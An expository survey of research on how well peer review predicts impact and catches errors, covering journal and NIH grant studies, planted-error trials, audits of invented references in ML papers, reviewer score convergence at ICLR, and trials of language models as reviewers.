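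The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited manuscripts, and editors turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers. Because the journals accepted only 6% of submissions, picking 62 manuscripts at random would also have missed all 14 about 41% of the time. Editors rejected 772 manuscripts without review at one or more of the journals, so a typical group of 14 would include about 11 of them.

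Still, the journals should have done better than random selection. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.30 with later citations, they would have missed all 14 only about 4% of the time. Publication in *The Lancet* also brings attention, which should have lifted some accepted papers into the top group. The result therefore suggests that the journals were poor at recognizing the most influential papers, though 14 papers are too few to show how poor. Reviewers never saw most of the papers, so the result isn't mainly evidence about reviewers.

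On average, editors and reviewers had some foresight. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than those they rejected after review. Manuscripts with lower reviewer ratings also got fewer citations, whether or not the journals accepted them.

Two details of that finding resemble the NeurIPS follow-up. Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?*, a survey of research on this question, that Siler and colleagues had enough reviews to compare ratings and citations for 89 rejected and 40 accepted papers. The correlation was weak but detectable among the rejected papers, and positive but too weak to distinguish from chance among the accepted ones. With 40 papers, only a correlation above about 0.3 would have been detectable, so the result for accepted papers is very weak evidence that there is no correlation.

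Clancy also noted that every highly cited reject found a journal within 500 days of the original submission, so the mistaken rejections delayed these papers but didn't prevent their publication. Other authors may have given up on good papers after a rejection, and nobody knows how many citations those would have received.

Editors do not seem to be good at forecasting citations even when they try. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, editors at the *BMJ* predicted how highly cited manuscripts would be. Agreement between predictions and outcomes, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27 depending on the editor. They often expected few citations for papers that got many, and many for papers that got few. But editors may not be trying to select the most cited papers. A medical journal can sensibly reject an excellent laboratory study because the journal's readers are practicing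 doctors.

At less famous journals, accepted papers average more citations than rejected ones. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 128 papers accepted by the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* averaged 8.1 citations in three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including those never published anywhere. Other journals published 243 of the 331 rejected manuscripts, on average almost nine months later. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers in a journal of social simulation averaged 34.4 citations, compared with 13.7 for manuscripts the journal had rejected that later appeared elsewhere. Neither comparison separates the editors' judgment from the effects of publication itself.

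### Grants and the opposite asymmetry

Studies of research grants have much larger samples. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, the share of applications that its reviewers rated as highly or higher, so lower scores are better. Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, and counted the papers that came out of each grant and the citations to those papers. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces their paper with notes.

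Li and Agha compared funded grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, previous grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous applicants.

The relationship was strongest at the very top, the reverse of the NeurIPS pattern. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than grants with scores near 10, a difference as large as the average number of such papers per grant. The difference between scores of 20 and 30 was only 0.0004.

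After allowing for applicants' records, Li and Agha found no evidence that better scores helped to screen out work with few citations. Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half by citations, perhaps because they produced more papers of every kind. But this can't show that the NIH is bad at rejecting poor proposals, because the proposals with the worst scores never got funding and so had no results to count.

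Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, arguing that the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. A random grant from the more cited half would have a better score than a random grant from the less cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

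Part of the disagreement comes from range restriction. If every application had a percentile score, the standard deviation would be about 29 points. It was 10.2 among the grants Li and Agha studied and about 5.6 among those Fang and colleagues kept. A correlation calculated from a fifth of the normal spread is bound to be small. If the relationship were linear, a correlation of 0.09 in that narrow range would correspond to about 0.4 across all applications. The relationship isn't linear, so 0.4 is too rough to rely on, but the small correlation is still weak evidence about reviewers' ability overall.

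The two papers also measured success differently. Clancy thought Fang and colleagues reached a more negative result because they used raw citation counts, while Li and Agha used a model of proportional differences. Clancy preferred the proportional model for data in which a few grants receive most of the citations. Fang and colleagues fairly objected to the original analysis because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding became more competitive, so recent grants would have both better scores and more citations whatever the reviewers did. Li and Agha's comparisons within a single year should remove that problem.

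A weak correlation can go with a large average difference. Fang and colleagues found that each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points would mean about 96 fewer, compared with an average of 291 in Li and Agha's full sample. Outcomes vary so widely that a score is a poor guide to any one grant, but a funder choosing thousands of grants could still gain a lot by following the scores. Fang and colleagues instead suggested that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

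Both analyses found that grants with the very best scores differed from the rest. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better got significantly more citations than the others, while those with scores from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. NIH panels may be able to recognize exceptional proposals because more people judge them. Lindner and Nakamura explain that three reviewers give preliminary scores, the full panel discusses about half of the applications, and then every eligible member scores those applications.

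Lindner and Nakamura thought that studies of funded grants couldn't properly test peer review. The NIH funded 17% of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. If the NIH had strictly followed the scores, about 15% of the grants would have gone to other applicants. Officials funded some promising applications out of score order and negotiated changes to projects, so the scores described different research from what took place. The NeurIPS data have the same problems, because area chairs make exceptions and authors revise their papers after rejection.

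A 2009 US stimulus law allowed a better test by giving the NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim (2015) that compared these projects with normally funded ones. The normally funded projects produced 13% more papers. They also had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the 5% most cited, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects.

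The NIH reviewers had therefore judged the rejected proposals correctly on average, since those proposals did somewhat worse than the normally funded ones when they received funding. The difference was modest, even though the normally funded group included the proposals with the best scores. Comparing only the proposals that just passed with those that just failed would probably have shown a smaller difference.

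### Ecology, economics and sociology

Ecology journals appear to be good at both rejecting weak papers and accepting strong ones. For *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals where they had sent each paper before it was published, and received 10,580 usable answers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to get more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Papers that later ranked in the top tenth of their journal by citations were 23% as likely as other papers to be rejected without review, and 41% as likely to be rejected after review.

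The 3.8% figure overstates how well the journals judged merit. Most rejected papers (78%) moved to journals with a lower impact factor, which is the average number of recent citations per article, and they came out later. Both can reduce a paper's citations whatever its merit. When Paine and Fox compared rejected papers with others in the journal that finally published them, 9.2% were in the most-cited tenth, so they were almost as likely as other papers there to be highly cited.

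Rejected papers that moved to a journal with a similar impact factor got 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there that no other journal had rejected, and those that moved to a journal with a higher one got 22% fewer. This comparison is fairer because both groups appeared in the same journal, and it suggests that the original editors had noticed a real difference between the papers. The survey leaves out papers that were never published. Authors also seem to have underreported rejections, since the rejection rates in the survey were only 58% to 71% of the true rates at the five journals where Paine and Fox could check.

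Economists often post drafts before submitting them, so researchers can follow a paper's citations whether or not a journal accepts it. Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Among rejected papers, those with better recommendations were also cited more, so the journals' prestige can't fully explain the link between recommendations and citations.

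The exception in Clancy's survey is sociology. Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relationship between reviewers' ratings and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* had published in the 1970s. They thought the reviewers weren't trying to predict influence. Only about 20% of reviewers' positive comments and 6% of their negative ones were about the choice of topic. But all 167 articles had been accepted, and this restriction of range would shrink an overall correlation of 0.30 to about 0.15, which is only just detectable in a sample of that size.

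## Whether bad papers are kept out

The better test of whether peer review keeps faulty papers out is whether reviewers find the faults. Neither citations nor low scores can show whether faulty papers are kept out. A reviewer may give a low score to a paper with a false proof because the subject seems dull, and the next committee may like the subject. A reviewer may also notice a mistake and recommend acceptance anyway.

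### Planted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of the subject.

Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses in a paper when they don't know the authors' names, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and reviewers in every group found an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses. But reviewers who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. If it is real, knowing the names made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection without helping them find more weaknesses.

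Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each reviewer got the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Reviewers varied a lot. If they all had the same chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation for the first paper would be at most 1.4, but *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review, gives it as 1.9.

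A committee catches more errors than a single reviewer does. If each of three reviewers independently has a 29% chance of spotting an error, at least one of them will spot it 64% of the time, so they would find five or six of the nine errors. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the others too.

The low counts probably don't come from reviewers who stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject a paper, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, where a trial assigns patients to treatments in a way that makes the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Either finding a serious fault makes rejection more likely, or careful readers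 are more likely to do both. But some reviewers were willing to publish a paper with nine major errors.

According to ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review, reviewers in the same trial who had taken a workshop or a self-taught course found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. The training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers, found no effect on the quality of reports, though results varied between the trials.

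Reviewers can also miss a fault in a paper's main argument. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a study in which 68% of reviewers did not realize that the results of a made-up manuscript failed to support its conclusions.

### Planted errors in machine learning papers

No machine learning conference seems to have published a test like this of its human reviewers. Results from medical reviewers may not apply to them, since clinical trials have standard weak points that reviewers can learn to look for, while a machine learning paper may combine a new proof with large experiments that nobody can rerun quickly.

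Researchers have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put 180 errors into machine learning papers. The two best systems each caught 84% of the general errors, which exclude mistakes in citations, numbers and mathematics. Two systems built specifically to review machine learning papers caught 1.7% and 2.8% of all the errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) altered one finding, result or conclusion in each of 115 papers, and the best system caught 27% of the alterations.

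These figures can't replace figures for human reviewers, but they suggest that reviewing a paper and checking it for errors are different tasks. *FLAWS* (2025), another test of this kind, describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when researchers asked it to review them, but did better when they asked it to look for errors. Conferences mostly ask human reviewers to review papers rather than look for errors.

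Some faults are hard for any reader to detect from the paper alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

### Mistakes in accepted papers

Another approach is to look for mistakes in papers that have already passed review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The researchers told the model to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. A second pass removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might affect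 a paper's results or mislead its readers.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the mistakes were mathematical. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed all 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those. Together, these results imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

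The count of substantive mistakes is less certain. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 substantive and the human judges called 86, but they agreed on only 62. The category is also broad enough to include a hundredfold overstatement of a dataset's size, which is misleading but may not affect the paper's results.

Other examples are more serious. An ICLR 2021 paper claimed to prove that a certain kind of neural network always gives different graphs different representations. The human judge disproved the theorem with two graphs of two unconnected nodes each. In an ICLR 2020 paper on control theory, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The reviewers either missed these errors or let them through.

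NeurIPS papers from 2025 had 5.9 reported mistakes on average, up from 3.8 in 2021. The average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't explain all of the increase.

The researchers examined no rejected papers, so they can't show whether review reduces mistakes. Review would be a useful filter if rejected papers averaged ten mistakes, but it would hardly filter for correctness if they averaged five. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, and the checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so checking 1,600 of them would cost under $800.

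### Invented references

Checking that a reference exists is easier than checking that a proof is correct. Language models sometimes invent plausible references, and some authors include them without checking. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers for GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text. They list 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, although the page also gives the number of papers as 51. Fortune (2026) reported hundreds of invented references, more than the published list contains.

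The software flagged references that it could not find online, and GPTZero's staff checked each one. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type and judged 66 to be entirely invented, while 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a paper they never wrote. Some should have been obvious, such as one that listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another that listed "Firstname Lastname and Others". Ansari also noted that GPTZero had found more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, including in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10.

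In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing, and their workshops. Software flagged 2,950 papers for references whose titles matched nothing in the databases. Sakai and colleagues checked these by hand and found an invented reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

They also compared accepted papers with submissions, which few audits do. About a fifth of authors had let the conferences' shared reviewing system publish their submissions. In the 2025 rounds that led to ACL, the software flagged 30% of these submissions for possible invented references, compared with 18% of the papers ACL published. For EMNLP, the figures were 24% and 19%. Nobody checked the flagged submissions by hand, and nine in ten of the flagged published papers were false alarms, so the difference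 may have little to do with invented references.

Papers with four or more suspect references allow a better comparison, because three-quarters of those in the published set contained an invented reference. Such papers made up 1.4% of the public submissions in 2025 and at most 0.7% of that year's published papers. Review may have filtered out some of them, but authors could also have corrected their references before publication.

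Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers across the sciences. They estimated the rate of invented references by measuring how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models became common. The rate was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But moderators are not peer reviewers, and an estimated 79% of the invented references still got onto the site.

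Journals rarely removed invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 papers with untraceable references from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before review, to their published versions. About 85% of the invented references were still there. This comparison covers only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't measure how often editors and reviewers reject papers because of such references.

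An audit's error can also be far larger than the effect it measures. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. Nearly all of these were real references that the software had misread, and the corrected figure was 0.14%.

An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Sakai and colleagues argue that the conferences accepted these papers for their substance and should not punish the authors afterwards. The NeurIPS audit is still good evidence that reviewers seldom look up references, since they missed even one credited to "Firstname Lastname".

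### Machine-written papers

Nonsense papers could pass review long before language models existed. *The Peer Review Process* describes SCIgen, a student-written program that generates meaningless computer science papers, some of which ended up in peer-reviewed journals. Modern systems write papers that make sense. In 2025 Sakana AI reported that it had submitted three entirely machine-written papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organizers' agreement, and that one had scored high enough for acceptance. This was an easier test than the main conference, because workshops accept a larger share of papers.

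There is no reliable count of machine-written papers at the main conferences. GPTZero's list marks some accepted NeurIPS papers as probably AI-generated, but that label comes from the company's own detector, and nobody confirmed it with the authors. A machine-written paper is also not necessarily bad, but it is a problem if its authors have not checked it.

Some authors submit papers before their results are finished. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained unfinished results, found by computer search and verified by hand. One described its figures as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors still had to replace with real ones. Shah cautions that such statements don't prove that an AI wrote the paper or that the authors meant to mislead anyone. ICLR has not yet decided which papers to accept, so nobody knows whether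 its reviewers will reject all 20.

Talking to authors can reveal that they don't understand their own paper. In August 2026 Shah, who is also an editor-in-chief of TMLR, took ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss the work. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shah met the authors for seven papers, and for three of these, they could not answer basic questions about the problem they had studied, their notation or their claims. TMLR rejected all ten submissions. Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the result doesn't show how often authors with accepted papers would fail the same test.

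### Why one rejection does not remove a paper

A conference that rejects a paper only keeps it out of that conference. The authors can submit it elsewhere a few weeks later, and a new committee will judge it. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected. If that were every rejected paper's chance with each new committee, the chance of getting in on one of four more tries would be

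$$1 - 0.851^4 \approx 0.48.$$

This is an upper bound, because 14.9% is an average over papers with very different chances. If 14.9% of the rejected papers were certain to get in next time and the rest had no chance, the average would be the same, but only 14.9% would be accepted even after four more tries. The true figure lies between these extremes, because the papers that get in early are mostly the better ones, and those left over have worse chances.

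In the bell-curve model that reproduces the 2021 split decisions, a rejected paper has an estimated 15% chance of acceptance on its first resubmission. The chance falls to 11%, 9% and 8% on the next three, and 36% of rejected papers get in within four resubmissions. The table shows the model's results for papers of different quality, where quality means reviewers' shared judgment of a paper.

| Quality, as a percentile of submissions | Chance of acceptance per committee | Chance of acceptance in five submissions |
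|---|---|---|
| 16th | 1% | 6% |
| 31st | 5% | 21% |
| 50th | 13% | 50% |
| 69th | 29% | 81% |
| 84th | 50% | 97% |

A paper of median quality has an even chance of getting into a conference that accepts fewer than a quarter of its submissions, if its authors submit it five times. At about twenty weeks per decision, five submissions would take around two years. The weakest papers usually fail however often their authors submit them.

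The calculation assumes that authors never revise the paper and always resubmit it to an equally selective conference. Revising it or choosing a less selective venue would improve their chances, so more than 48% of rejected papers could eventually appear somewhere. Nobody seems to have counted how many times rejected machine learning papers are resubmitted. The best evidence is that at least a fifth of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later reached a top-tier venue.

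### Which faults get through

Review works best against papers that look weak to most readers, because nearly any three reviewers will reject them. In the simulations for *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, today's process accepts only 5% of papers from the bottom half of submissions, but there are so many of these papers that they still make up about one in ten accepted papers.

Peer review is much worse at catching faults that readers see only if they check, such as a false step in an appendix, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a result that the authors left out. Models fitted to reviewers' agreement can't measure this weakness, because an error that nobody notices doesn't lower anybody's score.

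Resubmission makes such errors harder to stop. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting a serious error, as at the *BMJ*, then a committee of three will miss it 36% of the time. Over five submissions, the chance that at least one committee misses it is about 90%. Authors can correct the error after the first warning, and many presumably do. If they don't, the next committee often won't have the earlier reviews and will have to find the error again.

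## Whether more agreement means better choices

Conferences could make their committees agree more, for example by having reviewers talk until their scores converge or by using language models that judge papers in similar ways. Either might make decisions more consistent without making them better. Cortes and Lawrence imagined an extreme case, in which committees judge papers by counting references. Since every committee makes mistakes, they asked whether it is worse for all committees to make the same ones. They thought variation could be less harmful, because it can stop committees from rejecting one type of paper every time.

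Suppose a good paper on an unfashionable subject has a 30% chance with each committee, independently of the others. It would then have an 83% chance of acceptance within five submissions. If every reviewer shared the same prejudice against the subject, the paper would never get in. But variation between committees also means that some faulty papers eventually get accepted.

Shared errors are also harder to average away. A review score can be written as $S = T + B + E$, where $T$ is the paper's merit, $B$ is a bias common to all reviewers and $E$ is one reviewer's own error. Both $T$ and $B$ count as agreement when reliability is measured. The table compares two imaginary conferences with three reviewers per committee. At both, merit has a variance of 1 and the errors in a single review have a total variance of 3.

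| Correlation between | All errors individual | Two-thirds of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of one paper | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Two committees' average scores | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One review and merit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A committee's average score and merit | 0.71 | 0.55 |

A single reviewer is equally good at both conferences. The second conference's committees are much more consistent but worse at judging merit. Adding reviewers there would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the last correlation only from 0.55 to 0.58.

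### What discussion does to scores

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 before and after reviewers had read the authors' replies and one another's reviews. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and raised nearly all the others. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9% to 10%.

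The gap between reviewers' scores shrank most for orals, the top tier of accepted papers, by 41% and 48% in the two years. It generally shrank by less than 7% for rejected and withdrawn papers. ICLR chooses its orals after the discussion, and a paper is more likely to become one if a doubtful reviewer has raised their score. The orals are therefore partly selected for agreement, so the greater convergence among their reviewers doesn't by itself show that discussion helps reviewers recognize good work.

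Some of the convergence had little to do with authors' replies. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers made many changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the reviews' release, when they could read one another's opinions but authors had hardly had time to answer. After score changes, nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% by first scores had dropped out of the top 30%, and over 40% of those in the top 5% had dropped out of the top 5%.

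Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers mostly raised their scores toward those of more favorable colleagues. In 2025, reviewers raised about half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other scores, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. Among papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Nearly all of this gain came from higher scores for papers that ICLR later accepted, though the records don't show whether the higher scores led to acceptance or followed a decision that was already forming.

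Comparing two independent committees can help show whether reviewers learned something about a paper during discussion or deferred to one another. If discussion brings out facts about the paper, both committees should learn them and their scores should move closer together. Beygelzimer and colleagues found almost no such movement at NeurIPS in 2021, where the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

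Review noise fell between the first and final scores at ICLR 2023. If it fell because reviewers understood the papers better, the correlation between two committees of four reviewers should have risen from 0.59 to 0.75. The NeurIPS result suggests that discussion mostly brings reviewers into agreement with their own committee, not with another committee reviewing the same paper. But that result comes from a different conference, and some authors put more effort into answering one committee than the other, which could have hidden a real gain.

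### Replaying the score changes

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what would happen if reviewers changed their scores without learning anything new. They fitted their model to the first scores of 5,449 papers from ICLR 2024 and 8,541 from ICLR 2025, then generated conferences of 40,000 papers whose quality they knew. For each simulated score, they randomly picked a real review that had started at the same score and a similar distance from its paper's other scores, and copied its final score. They accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average scores, once using the first scores and once using the final ones.

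| | 2024, first scores | 2024, final scores | 2025, first scores | 2025, final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% | 62.8% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 57.7% |

Reviewers agreed more after changing their scores, but the set of accepted papers got worse. The changes replaced about a fifth of the accepted papers. Only 32% of the papers added belonged there, the same as random selection would achieve, compared with 49% of the papers removed.

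The simulation was almost bound to find that selection got worse. Each change depended only on the first scores and chance, so it could not add information about the paper, and the random draw added noise. The simulation is still useful because it measures the loss, between three and four percentage points, and shows that agreement can rise a lot while accuracy falls.

The replay treats a reviewer who corrects a mistake after a rebuttal the same as one who gives in to colleagues, even though the correction improves the decision. For example, a reviewer who misread a proof might raise the score after the authors point to the missing step. Nearly all changes are upward, but that doesn't show which happened, because authors use rebuttals only to argue for their paper, and even an open-minded reviewer would mostly raise scores. Arbuzov and colleagues cite another study of the same two years in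 which reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when authors had replied and 2.7% when they had not. That fits with persuasion, but authors may also be less likely to reply when they see no hope.

The replay reproduced only about three-fifths of the real gain in agreement. The rest could come from several reviewers accepting the same good argument, or from an area chair pressing them all to agree. The replay also can't measure errors that all reviewers share.

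### Committees of language models

Language models could make reviewing more consistent than discussion does. The model committees in *APRES*, which ranked papers by comparing them in pairs, often disagreed less than the human committees at NeurIPS, especially when both models came from the same company. But some pairs of models from different companies disagreed more often than random committees would. Models from the same company may agree partly because they have similar tendencies.

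*APRES* also tests validity. A model searched for the list of reviewing criteria that best predicted citations a year later. Predictions from the best lists were off by about 2 citations per paper on average, compared with about 5 for predictions from human review scores. However, *APRES* reports an error of 5.3 for guessing the average every time, although the papers averaged only 2.07 citations. Because citation counts can't be negative, this average error can't be more than twice the average count, or 4.14, unless the test papers got many more citations than the rest. Human reviewers also weren't trying to predict citations, so the comparison is weak evidence that the models choose better papers.

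Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The systems' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Two human reviewers' opinions of an ICLR 2026 paper had a correlation of only about 0.20, and with 60 papers the margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the 0.15 doesn't show that the systems agree with humans less than humans agree with each other. The gap between 0.49 and 0.15 is more informative, because it suggests that the systems share preferences that human reviewers don't.

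Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI-written reviews at the real conference. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But only about a fifth of reviews were AI-written, so most papers had several human scores to average and one AI score. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written, so the gap could exist even if human and AI reviewers were equally good.

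Reviewers' use of language models may already be making reviews less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and count those shared by two reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, the shared problems rose from 12.0% of the shorter list in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers raised about as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.46 new ones on average, down from 6.12.

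Gusev found that two reviews flagged by a detector of AI-written text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this, because the overlap between older human reviews rose by less than one point when a model polished or rewrote them. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used models in ways that leave no trace in the text.

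The noise in first-round review scores at ICLR rose slightly from 2026 to 2027, so reviewers repeated more of one another's criticisms without agreeing more about how good the papers were. This is bad because a committee catches more errors than one reviewer only if its members notice different things.

### Do models reject better than they select?

Several studies have found that models are too generous to weak papers. This is almost the reverse of the pattern that Cortes and Lawrence described, in which reviewers recognize weak papers but struggle to tell which of the others are best.

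The largest study tested hypotheses rather than papers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in those preprints. The 6,749 participants rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and whether they would pursue it. Removing careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings.

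Bao and colleagues then gave the same instructions to three models. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened their range. When choosing the more novel of two ideas, the models agreed with the scientists between 53% and 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, and they rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent.

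If models added a point to every score, a conference that accepts the top quarter of papers would still accept the same ones. Inflated scores matter if models add more to weak papers than to strong ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found this pattern in 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Models gave an average score of 6.86 and humans 5.70, and the gap was largest for papers that human reviewers had rated low.

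Part of that pattern is a statistical effect. Some papers have low scores because they happened to get harsh reviewers, so any new reviewer, human or machine, would tend to rate them higher. To account for this, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by the score from one human review, then compared the papers' other human reviews with fully AI-written ones. The AI-written reviews gave higher scores at every level, and their scores were barely higher for better papers than for weaker ones. Such reviews would be poor at both rejecting bad papers and picking good ones.

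Generosity also varies between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models. Most rated papers too high by human standards, by as much as 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rated them too low. A conference could therefore get harsh reviews instead of lenient ones by switching models.

Models, like human reviewers, may be worse at picking out the best papers than at rejecting bad ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the gap between posters and orals in the human scores. This comparison favored the human scores, which had helped determine which papers became orals. In *APRES*, however, papers that the models ranked higher were more likely to be spotlights or orals, possibly because comparing two papers avoids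 giving nearly everything the same score.

Models may also prefer machine-written text, an error that a whole committee of models could share. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written papers on matched topics. Two human judges each chose the better paper in the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They picked the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

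None of these studies settles whether models are better at rejecting bad papers than at picking good ones. Most compare models with human scores or conference decisions, which are unreliable, and many of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The clearest pattern is that models score papers in too narrow a range, which makes it harder to tell papers apart at either end of the scale.

### Models as aids to human reviewers

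Most conferences that allow language models in reviewing use them to assist people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of this that ICML ran in 2026. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban.

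ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. The organizers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random and compared their scores on 940 papers with reviewers under both policies. The difference was 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

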